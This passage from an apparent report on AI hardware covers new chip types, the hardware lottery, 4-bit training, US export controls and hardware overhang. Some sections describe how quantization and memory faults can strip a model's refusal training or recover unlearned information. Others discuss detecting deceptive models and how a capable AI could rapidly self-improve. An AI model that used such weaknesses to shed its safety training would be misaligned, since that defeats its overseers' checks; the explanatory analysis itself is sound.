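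Digital computing in memory avoids the noise of analog circuits by placing small arithmetic circuits next to the memory. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* calls computing in memory the holy grail for inference, but casts doubt on the analog approach because most companies that tried it have failed or gone back to digital logic.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate how nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a short pulse, called a spike, only when the total passes a threshold. The chip keeps the weights beside the neurons and does work only where a spike arrives. When the input changes little, as with video from a security camera at night, most of the chip is idle and uses little power.

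Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is the best-known recent example. In 2025 researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters on it. They reported preliminary results in which it ran up to three times as fast as conventional models of similar size on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices, using half the energy. The model was unusual in avoiding ordinary matrix multiplication, so the gain comes from the model and the chip together. The result is also weak evidence about data centres, where the models are much larger and the GPUs more efficient.

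The biggest obstacle is that most current AI does not suit these chips. In an ordinary neural network nearly every neuron is active for every input, so a chip that saves energy on inactive neurons saves little. Spikes also make training harder. The standard method calculates how the error would change if a weight changed slightly, but a slight change usually either has no effect on a spike or makes it appear or disappear. Researchers have workarounds, but they still have to adapt the model and the software for each chip.

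### Thermodynamic chips

Random fluctuations are a nuisance in analog memory, but thermodynamic chips depend on them. Their circuits constantly change state because of heat. After the circuits have settled, the probability of finding them in a state with energy E is proportional to

e^(−E / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A state whose energy is 0.69 kT higher than another's therefore occurs half as often. The programmer sets the connections so that good answers have low energy, waits, and reads out a state as a random sample. A digital chip needs many operations to produce a sample from a complicated distribution.

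The best-documented measurement comes from a very small system of eight connected circuits on a board, which drew random samples and inverted 8-by-8 matrices. The American company Normal Computing described it in *Nature Communications* in 2025 and finished the design of its first chip, CN101, in August of that year. Extropic, also American, is offering early access to its Z1 chip and received $75 million from the US Department of Commerce. Both companies claim energy savings of up to 1,000 times. Quantum Frontier treats these figures as goals because the companies chose the tasks and the digital chips for comparison, and nobody has run an independent benchmark.

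Thermodynamic chips would speed up current language models only a little, even if the claims about the chips were true. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion arithmetic operations to work out the probabilities for the next token, then makes a single random choice. A chip that is good at random choices speeds up only that last step. Thermodynamic chips would need different models, such as energy-based ones, in which most of the work is sampling.

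### Early signs of a change

Years before most successful changes of hardware, somebody had already used the new hardware for a real job. IBM demonstrated its transistor calculator in 1954, five years before the 7090. Oh and Jung ran a text detector on a graphics card eight years before AlexNet. These experiments were useful early signs because they ran complete tasks, including the time lost in moving data, on hardware that people could soon buy.

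Buyers in another market usually paid for the improvements in the meantime, as hearing-aid makers did for transistors and gamers for GPUs. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found that some technologies improved a great deal before manufacturers had much production experience. A forecaster who looks only at sales would miss this early improvement. Finally, shortly before adoption became widespread, a tool or standard made the move easier for programmers, such as CUDA for GPUs or a common message-passing standard for clusters.

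These signs also preceded some failures. Gallium arsenide chips had paying customers in military electronics and radio, and Lisp machines did real work for satisfied users. But in both cases the older hardware was improving quickly and sold in much larger numbers. A forecaster in 1985 who compared how fast the old and new hardware were improving would have been more cautious than one who had only tried a Lisp machine.

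Of the four current candidates, optical chips have the clearest source of money from another market. Several start-ups that set out to build optical computers now make optical links between conventional chips. Lightmatter has raised $850 million and joined the programme through which Nvidia connects other companies' chips to its own. The chip maker Marvell bought Celestial AI, another maker of optical links, for $3.25 billion. If links sold in large numbers, manufacturers would learn to make optical parts cheaply, as they did with GPUs through sales for gaming. But a link only has to carry a 0 or a 1 correctly, so the success of links would not solve the problem of precision in optical arithmetic.

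Analog and neuromorphic chips have small markets in sensors and portable devices, while thermodynamic chips have hardly any sales. The most informative next step for any of them would be an independent test that runs a complete, widely used model and measures the energy used for conversion, memory and cooling, which makers most often leave out of their own figures. The results might not correctly predict which chip will eventually win.

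## How the dominant hardware shapes AI capability

The dominant chips affect what AI can do by setting the price of computing and by making some research ideas much easier to test than others. Researchers developed today's models mostly on GPUs and TPUs, and kept the designs that ran well there. Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips would need different models.

### The hardware lottery

The second effect is Sara Hooker's hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives.

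Her oldest example is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. A century later, engineers using vacuum tubes had to rediscover some of his ideas, such as letting a program choose its next step based on a result. Similarly, researchers published the standard method for training neural networks several times between the 1960s and 1988, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but the field accepted deep networks only after GPUs made them practical.

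Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1980s most AI researchers worked with logical rules, which were easy to write in the languages Lisp and Prolog. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, and Hooker suspects that these languages contributed to the popularity of rules.

Neural networks had lacked training data as well as suitable hardware, since AlexNet needed 1.2 million labelled photographs. Hooker's argument allows for both causes, because an idea needs several things to succeed and unsuitable hardware is enough to stop it.

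Capsule networks illustrate her prediction that specialised chips would put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. This 2017 image-recognition design was meant to cope better with rotated objects. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip must stay useful for more than three years to recover its cost, so designers favour calculations that customers already need over those that only a new idea would use.

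In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) of Google DeepMind similarly worries that chips designed for transformers might hold back text diffusion. In this method, a model refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. But Yazdanbakhsh also sees a benefit, because shared hardware concentrates effort on methods that already work.

### Why transformers suit GPUs

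Before the transformer appeared in 2017, the main networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates at each token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous one. The network cannot process token 100 until it has finished token 99. Each layer of a transformer instead compares every token with the earlier ones, an operation called attention, and keeps no running state. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the layer can process all the tokens together.

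Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens, and each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A recurrent layer's state is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and the layer multiplies it by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at every token. A transformer layer multiplies all the tokens by a matrix of the same size.

| | Recurrent layer | Transformer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in total | 69 billion | 69 billion |
| Multiplications that can run at once | 17 million | 69 billion |
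| Matrix products that must run in sequence | 4,096 | 1 |

A real transformer layer contains several such products, and each of attention's two main steps adds as many as 69 billion more multiplications. The multiplications within each step are also independent of one another.

At peak speed, an Nvidia H100 would finish the transformer's matrix product in about 0.14 milliseconds. The recurrent layer uses its whole 34-megabyte matrix again for each token. If the chip reads the matrix from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) every time, the reads alone take 41 milliseconds in total, about 300 times as long.

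Processing texts in batches reduces the waste, and about 300 texts would keep one H100 busy. But those texts contain 1.2 million tokens, so 1,000 GPUs working this way would process 1.2 billion tokens before each update to the weights. Beyond a certain batch size, more examples hardly improve the update, so the extra computing is wasted.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) identifies parallel training as a key reason transformers replaced recurrent networks so quickly. This advantage disappears when the trained model generates text one token at a time. A transformer's stored results then grow with the text, while a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

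### What cheaper computing buys

Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 2.04. If chips do four times as much work per dollar, the same budget pays for twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and the loss falls to 1.98. At the recent rate of 49% a year, chips take about three and a half years to improve that much. Each further fourfold improvement lowers the loss by a little less than the one before.

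*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes similar diminishing returns in machine translation. From 2005, Google's translation scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the training data doubled. A small fall in loss can still greatly change what a model can do, but the formula does not predict which skills will improve.

### Fewer bits per number

Chip makers have also made computing cheaper by using numbers with fewer bits. The table gives peak speeds from *Delta-Matching* (2026), in thousands of trillions of operations a second. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, are preliminary.

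| Nvidia GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | not supported |
| B200 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

Rubin is almost four times as fast as the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but only 1.8 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. A training method that needs 16-bit numbers therefore gets less than half the improvement. Hooker predicted this kind of penalty for unusual methods.

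Training in 8 bits is already common. Training in 4 bits is harder because Nvidia's format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale is 2 and the available values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and their negatives. A 5 then rounds to 4 or 6, and 0.4 rounds to 0.

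*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how Nvidia's researchers limit rounding errors. Before rounding, they mix the numbers in some blocks so that one very large value does not cause the others to round to zero. They also round the training corrections up or down at random. In the block above, 4.5 becomes 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so the average is still 4.5. They keep longer numbers in about 15% of the layers.

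With these methods, Nvidia trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the training and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. On programming tests, it averaged 56.7%, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit model. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia's earlier work only simulated 4-bit rounding around 16-bit calculations, so the experiment measured accuracy but not speed. Nvidia has since used real 4-bit arithmetic in training, including for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 120 billion parameters.

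Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best of several published methods for 4-bit training. After a trillion tokens, the loss was within 1.2% of 16-bit training for a model with 8 billion parameters and within 0.81% for one with 30 billion. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so a short test can pick the wrong method.

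A loss of 1.2% sounds negligible, but by the DeepMind formula a model of this size would need about 1.6 times as much computing to make up for it. The 4-bit run must therefore be more than 1.6 times as fast in practice to be worthwhile on loss alone. The B200's fourfold advantage over 16 bits applies only to matrix products. If these take 60% of the training time, the whole run becomes only

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4) ≈ 1.8

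times as fast. The net gain would then be small. This estimate is rough, since DeepMind fitted the formula to other models and data, and Nvidia's test scores suffered less than its loss.

In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a training run on 64 GPUs and 100 billion tokens was 11% faster with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, but it ended with a loss of 2.36 instead of 2.31. Stopping the 16-bit run 10% earlier would have raised its loss by only about 0.01, according to the formula, so 16 bits was probably the better choice there.

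Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits is easier to justify after training, when it also reduces the data that the chip reads for each token. Developers still have to repeat their tests, including safety tests, after the conversion.

### Recurrent networks that run in parallel

If GPUs shut out every design except the transformer, recurrent networks should have stayed out of use. Researchers have instead found ways to train some of them in parallel. The simplest way is to make the update linear:

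hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Two updates in a row then combine into one of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The chip can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 4,096 tokens this takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. Mamba, a family of models introduced in 2023, uses this method. Nvidia mixes Mamba layers with a few attention layers in its Nemotron models, including *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters. Even very large models therefore no longer have to rely mainly on attention to connect tokens.

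But linear updates restrict what a network can compute. Danieli and colleagues trained single-layer models to tell whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Mamba-2 scored 51% and a transformer 53%, hardly better than guessing, while two recurrent networks with nonlinear updates scored 100%.

The method for training these nonlinear networks in parallel starts with a guess for all the states. It replaces the update with a linear approximation near the guess, solves that in parallel and uses the answer as the next guess. Three repetitions were enough, and each takes about 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens, or about 36 in total. This was up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program. *ParaTTT* (2026) applies a related method to layers that keep learning as they process input, and trains a model with 340 million parameters 4.9 times as fast as an earlier version.

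With 7 billion parameters, the nonlinear networks reached perplexities of 9.16 and 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba. (Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, so lower is better.) All four models were too lightly trained to show much about advanced skills. They scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, which is about what guessing would give.

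The researchers also had to change the recurrent networks to make the method computationally practical. In the original designs, each number in the state could affect all the others at the next token. The new versions remove most of these connections and use other layers to combine the numbers. GPUs can therefore run more kinds of network than one might expect from Hooker's argument, but researchers still have to adapt each one to the chip.

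### Do chips follow models?

*Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) reverses Hooker's order of events. It compares the history of image-generating models with that of AI chips and concludes that researchers chose models for the quality of their pictures, and chip makers reacted afterwards. For example, Nvidia added special support for transformers in its 2022 Hopper generation, five years after the transformer appeared.

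The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Tselepi and colleagues also write that early image models ran well on GPUs because the models' arithmetic happened to suit existing chips, which is Hooker's point. Once a type of model succeeds on the available chips, companies design the next chips for its users. Chip designers then have a reason to keep supporting that type of model, and model developers have a reason to keep building models that suit the chips.

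Some developers adapt their methods to details of a single hardware generation. Hopper's 8-bit matrix units kept only about 13 or 14 binary digits after the point when summing products. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that DeepSeek therefore moved V3's partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. In measurements, Blackwell kept 25 such digits for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer starting with that chip would have less need for this workaround.

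Designing the chip and the program together can bring much larger gains. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of Anton, a 2008 computer that simulated molecules 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware. AI models are harder to design for because they can change within weeks or months, while a chip takes two or three years to develop. Yazdanbakhsh recommends combining fixed circuits for common operations with a flexible unit for new ones, even if this makes the chip somewhat less efficient. Saphra and colleagues advise researchers to write programs for expected chips before those chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

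*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) attributes the dominance of matrix multiplication to the hardware lottery and proposes designing new algorithms together with chips based on the physics of their circuits. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that GPUs made the transformer "the path of least resistance" and proposes separate kinds of network for vision, sound and memory, as in the brain. Neither argument shows that the alternatives would work better, since the transformer could be both the most convenient design for GPUs and the best one known.

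### Delayed or lost

The hardware lottery does less harm if it only delays good ideas. Saphra and colleagues report that Holger Schwenk's team built a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but that the idea gained little support until 2014. Neural systems then won the field's main contests within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Nonlinear recurrent networks may be making a similar return.

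These examples include only ideas that somebody eventually revived. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware, so nobody can count the good ideas that researchers abandoned permanently. A delay also becomes harder to overcome with time, because the software and chips for the rival design improve. Still, the recurrent networks came back on ordinary GPUs once researchers found the right mathematical method, which did not require designing a chip.

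### If training became more parallel or more serial

The fit between chips and models also creates a risk for companies that have spent tens of billions of dollars on GPUs. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers what would happen to a data centre with a million GPUs if the best way to train models changed.

Training could become more parallel if models learned mainly from searching through many possible answers. Separate searches need little communication, so a company could spread them over many sites. A company that had already built one large data centre might have paid 20% too much to put everything in one place, but its GPUs would still be useful. Reinforcement learning, which relies on many generated answers, has already moved training some way in this direction.

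A more serial training method would make far less use of a large data centre. It might involve a recurrent network that cannot be trained in parallel, or billions of small updates that each depend on the last. One copy of the model might occupy a few dozen or a hundred GPUs, and adding more would slow training because of the extra communication. The rest of the data centre could run older models but could not help with the main training.

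The best hardware would then be a single very fast chip, such as Cerebras's. In Gwern's example, a company trains for half a year on a chip that takes one millisecond per step. A competitor whose GPUs take 50 milliseconds per step would need 25 years for the same training.

The factor of 50 is an assumption about training. When Golden and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Cerebras was only about 4.4 times as fast as an H100. At that ratio, the competitor would still face a serious delay, needing a little over two years. The newer methods for recurrent networks also make one route to serial training less likely, because they compute most of the sequence in parallel.

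Gwern puts the probability of the serial case below 25%, but thinks a company spending over $100 billion should spend at least $100 million on protection against it. He suggests buying an option to purchase Cerebras chips later, and perhaps buying a few immediately for research. If the serial case happened, a company with even a small number of these chips could train one competitive model on them and then use its GPUs to serve customers.

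## What a change of hardware does to AI safety and governance

When a company moves a model to a new kind of chip, it can measure within minutes whether the model runs faster, but it needs longer to find out whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Some of the methods that researchers use to check models may also stop working. New chips can also make government rules outdated. The United States wrote its export rules around the GPUs of 2022 and has had to revise them since.

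### Studying a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its weights and the values its neurons take as it processes a text. If they found a pattern that appeared whenever a model was about to deceive someone, for example, they could build a detector for it. Farr, Adiga and colleagues argue that this research assumes both that the internal structure of AI systems will stay similar enough for the same tools to keep working as the systems become more capable, and that researchers can reliably predict a system's behaviour from that structure.

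In the MoSSAIC framework (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), "substrate" means every layer beneath the one a researcher is studying. For someone who studies a model's weights, that includes the model's architecture, the software it runs on, such as CUDA, and the chip. Researchers can usually ignore these layers because they change slowly. If one does change, a finding about the weights may no longer hold, and researchers can't tell this from the weights alone.

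One of their examples is Mamba, the recurrent design that Nvidia mixes with attention. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that Mamba's calculation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they had to adapt tools made for transformers before using them on it. In a stranger example from 1996, Adrian Thompson let a program evolve a circuit on an FPGA to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were essential even though no wire connected them to the path from input to output. They apparently influenced their neighbours through electromagnetic fields, an effect that a diagram of the circuit's logic would not have shown.

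The argument matters most for hardware that needs different models. Moving from a GPU to a TPU doesn't change the weights or architecture, so a detector should still work despite small rounding differences. A neuromorphic chip would need a model whose units communicate in spikes, and researchers would have to build new tools for it. On an analog chip, the stored weights drift, so two copies of a model would differ slightly and each would change over time. But researchers did manage to adapt their tools to Mamba, which weakens the more pessimistic reading of the argument.

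### Number formats and memory faults

Quantization, which stores a finished model in fewer bits, is a smaller change but can still alter how safely the model behaves. Quantization programs are designed to keep the output of each layer close to the original. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this goal does nothing to protect a particular behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. It cites Kharinaev and colleagues, who found that quantized models could lose their safety training while still predicting text well, and Zhang and colleagues, who recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that models had been trained to forget.

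Rounding a model's weights can undo training. Suppose training the model to forget something changed a weight from 1.10 to 0.95. If the nearest available value is 1 in both cases, the rounded weight is the same as it would have been without that training.

The evidence on whether using fewer bits makes a model less safe is mixed. In the earlier research reviewed by *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), heavy quantization made models easier to misuse, but moderate quantization sometimes had the opposite effect. Methods that continue training during quantization reduced safety more consistently, which fits an earlier finding that even extra training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Larger models behaved more consistently across methods. Most of these studies tested models only in English.

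Memory faults can also change a model's weights, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists them with quantization among the simple changes that may weaken safety behaviour. The effect of these faults depends on the number format. Zahran and colleagues (2025) found that models stored as 8-bit floating-point numbers kept their safety behaviour best under deliberately caused faults. Models stored as 4-bit integers were almost as vulnerable as 16-bit ones.

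The risk of memory errors also depends on the chip. Lin and colleagues (2025) caused them on one Nvidia GPU, the A6000, but not on an RTX 3080 with the same type of memory or on an A100. They studied image-recognition models, so their result is about chip reliability, not whether models refuse requests. Error-correcting memory can repair single errors on the A6000, but Nvidia leaves it off by default because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows inference by 3–10%. A user can't tell from a model's answers which GPU it runs on or whether error correction is on.

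### Testing the system that people use

The obvious response is to repeat the safety tests on the deployed system, with its final number format and chip. *Q-resafe* (2025) measures how often a model follows harmful instructions before and after quantization, then adjusts the quantized model to restore its safety behaviour. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore refusals that a model lost in earlier fine-tuning, which takes less than 40 minutes on one gaming GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters.

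Repeated tests will still miss faults they weren't designed to find. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a configuration error on its TPU servers had sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to English questions. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were not affected. Anthropic admitted that its regular evaluations had not detected the drop in quality that users were reporting. Unlike these stray characters, a small change in how often a model refuses dangerous requests would be harmful and hard to notice.

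A company that runs its own models can test each version on each kind of chip. It can't do this once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then quantize the model and run it on other hardware. Interpretability findings are harder to recheck than refusals, since researchers must first establish that the pattern they found still exists and still means the same thing. Retesting is therefore mostly adequate for a change of vendor or number format, but less so for a change that brings in a new kind of model.

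### Why governments can control chips

Governments find chips easier to control than software or ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large data centres are hard to hide, a government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

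Governments can regulate AI through its hardware largely because a few companies control the supply. Nvidia sells most of the AI chips in data centres, TSMC manufactures most of the leading ones, and a handful of companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Since training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, rules for these companies affect almost everyone who wants to train one. That would change if many more companies could make good chips, or if developers could train leading models on ordinary consumer hardware.

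### How the US defines a controlled chip

The US government introduced its first definition in 2022 and replaced the main criteria a year later (Federal Register, 2023). The version in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has two categories. Both use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that can use several number formats is rated by its highest TPP. The definition also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

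| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

(A chip that is not made or sold for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800.)

Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the main limit by combining several small chips. A chip with a density of 5.92 reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 811 square millimetres, almost the size of an H100, so the test covers smaller chips that are as advanced as a large controlled one.

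Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368 and its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. That put it 32 points of TPP below the threshold in the third row of the table and 0.3 below the density threshold in the fourth. The government had to restrict it separately in April 2025, in a letter to Nvidia that referred to its memory and connection speeds.

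The rule names TPUs, FPGAs, ASICs and in-memory processors as well as GPUs, so switching from GPUs to other digital accelerators does not avoid the definition. Google's Ironwood TPU, for example, scores about 37,000 (2,307 × 16), more than twice the H100's score.

### Where the definition comes under strain

TPP is a poor measure of inference chips because it leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can generate text. The United States has partly corrected this. Since January 2026, it has reviewed licence applications for exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 meets neither, at about 36,000 and 8,000. The bureau reported that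 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the change by saying that "[e]xport controls should evolve with changes in technology".

The limits closely follow the design of Nvidia's GPUs. The new bandwidth limit, for example, refers to DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, but Groq's chips keep the weights in SRAM, which is much faster. One Groq chip also does much less arithmetic than an H100, so on arithmetic and DRAM bandwidth it would look weaker than an H200, even though it can answer a single user much faster. Groq would still need a licence for any chip that the main definition covers, and a buyer would need hundreds of the chips for a large model.

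More radical hardware would fit the definition even less well. The rule covers chips with "digital processing units" and counts steps that multiply two numbers and add a third. An optical or analog chip does most of this arithmetic outside its digital circuits, and it is unclear how many bits a noisy current should count as. A thermodynamic chip draws random samples instead of doing this arithmetic. None of these chips can yet replace a GPU for large models, so the government has time to write another definition.

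As more companies design chips, officials can't know what every new chip is for, so the rules put part of the burden on factories. When a factory or packaging company exports an advanced chip, the rules presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved designer can overcome this presumption by certifying the chip's scores. A factory or approved packager can also overcome it if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and they package it outside China. Nvidia's Blackwell is far above that limit. In November 2026 the government narrowed these options for some designers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

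The same rule extended controls to rented computing and moved the main test from the chip to the data centre. The limit is 12 million TPP, based on the total that a company based in China can use, whatever the mix of chips. Linked data centres are counted together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

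Regulating sales of computing time works better as hardware changes, but its legal basis is less certain. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate these sales.

Chinese production is a harder problem because better definitions cannot give the United States control over a chip that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. American rules can only restrict what those companies import, mainly manufacturing machines and HBM. This works for now because Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. If China learned to make good memory and enough processors, limits on Nvidia's exports would mostly affect whose chips Chinese companies bought.

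### Location checks and other measures on the chip

Smugglers can move a chip after its legal sale, so some lawmakers want chips to prove where they are. The Greek news site Liberal explains why satellite positioning is a poor choice. Smugglers can fake its signals, which often do not get through the walls of a data centre. The usual proposal is to time a message instead. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

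maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 1,200 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look further away than it is. The reply has to depend on a secret key inside the chip, or another device could answer in its place. Networks are often slow, so a slow reply proves little about where the chip is, and inspectors would still have to visit.

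Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that newer cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from message delays and data about the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than half the number in Colossus 1. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has not said how it will punish companies that refuse.

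In early December 2026 this was still a company policy, and no American law required location checks. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have given companies six months to add location checks to controlled chips and required exporters to report chips that went astray, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Congressional leaders had since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The current version would accept another way of monitoring stock instead of location tracking.

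The same package includes two other bills. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making machines to China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips, which could settle the doubt about the Commerce Department's powers. Eastland reports that the ban on sales would last at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated draft that would make it permanent.

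The Chip Security Act would also order a study of other chip security measures. Researchers have proposed chips that keep a signed record of their work, or that stop running unless their maker renews a licence. Such measures are more intrusive than location checks and could give hackers a new target. They could also put off buyers, as the Chinese regulator's suspicions about the H20 suggest.

Location checks and similar measures all depend on the chip's maker. If buyers move from Nvidia to several other vendors, each vendor has to build and maintain its own version. Google has less need for location checks on the TPUs in its own data centres, but it would need them for any it ships to customers. Chinese manufacturers have no reason to install an American system.

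### Whether existing hardware allows a sudden jump

The world now has millions of AI chips. If somebody discovered a much better AI method, developers could run it on these chips without waiting for more to be made. Writers on AI safety call this stock of computing a hardware overhang. A pause in AI training would make the overhang larger if companies kept buying chips in the meantime, especially because each new generation does more work for the same money.

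Some people argue that it is safer to develop AI as quickly as possible. They reason that if the most capable models always need a large share of the world's computing power, each advance can only be gradual, which gives society time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023 to defend fast development.

A sudden jump requires the new method to run well enough on existing hardware, though not necessarily efficiently. GPUs already run many kinds of program besides neural networks, so they would probably run another parallel method too. If a new method needed a hundredth as much arithmetic as current ones but ran on GPUs at a tenth of their usual speed, the same chips would still do ten times as much useful work.

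The hardware lottery also makes a new method more likely to run on existing chips, since researchers mostly develop ideas that suit GPUs and TPUs. A method that needed neuromorphic or thermodynamic hardware would have no hardware overhang, because hardly any such chips exist and building them would take years.

Some methods might need a lot of work before they run well on GPUs. Neural networks needed CUDA, and nonlinear recurrent networks needed new mathematics before they could train in parallel. Such work could delay a jump and give outsiders some warning, though AI systems that write good GPU code would shorten the delay. If the new method trained serially, most of a large data centre could not help with the training, but the data centre could run many copies of the trained model at once.

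The more closely chip makers fit their chips to today's models, the less useful those chips are likely to be for a very different one. Nvidia, for example, gave up most of the B300's 64-bit speed to make its 4-bit arithmetic faster, so a method that needed high precision would have much less usable computing power than you would expect from the number of chips.

Racing ahead may not prevent a sudden jump in AI capability, even if existing hardware allows one. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that intelligence may have thresholds. A model that needed much of the world's computing might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. Thousands of faster successors could soon follow, even if nobody had left any hardware idle.

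Another objection is that training a model is enough to create an overhang, because the same chips can run the model afterwards. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text. Chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore generate up to 30 trillion tokens in the next 90, or 3 trillion if they were a tenth as efficient at generating as at training. A copy generating ten tokens a second continuously would produce about 78 million in 90 days, so the chips could run roughly 39,000 copies even at the lower efficiency. Racing does not remove this jump, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.

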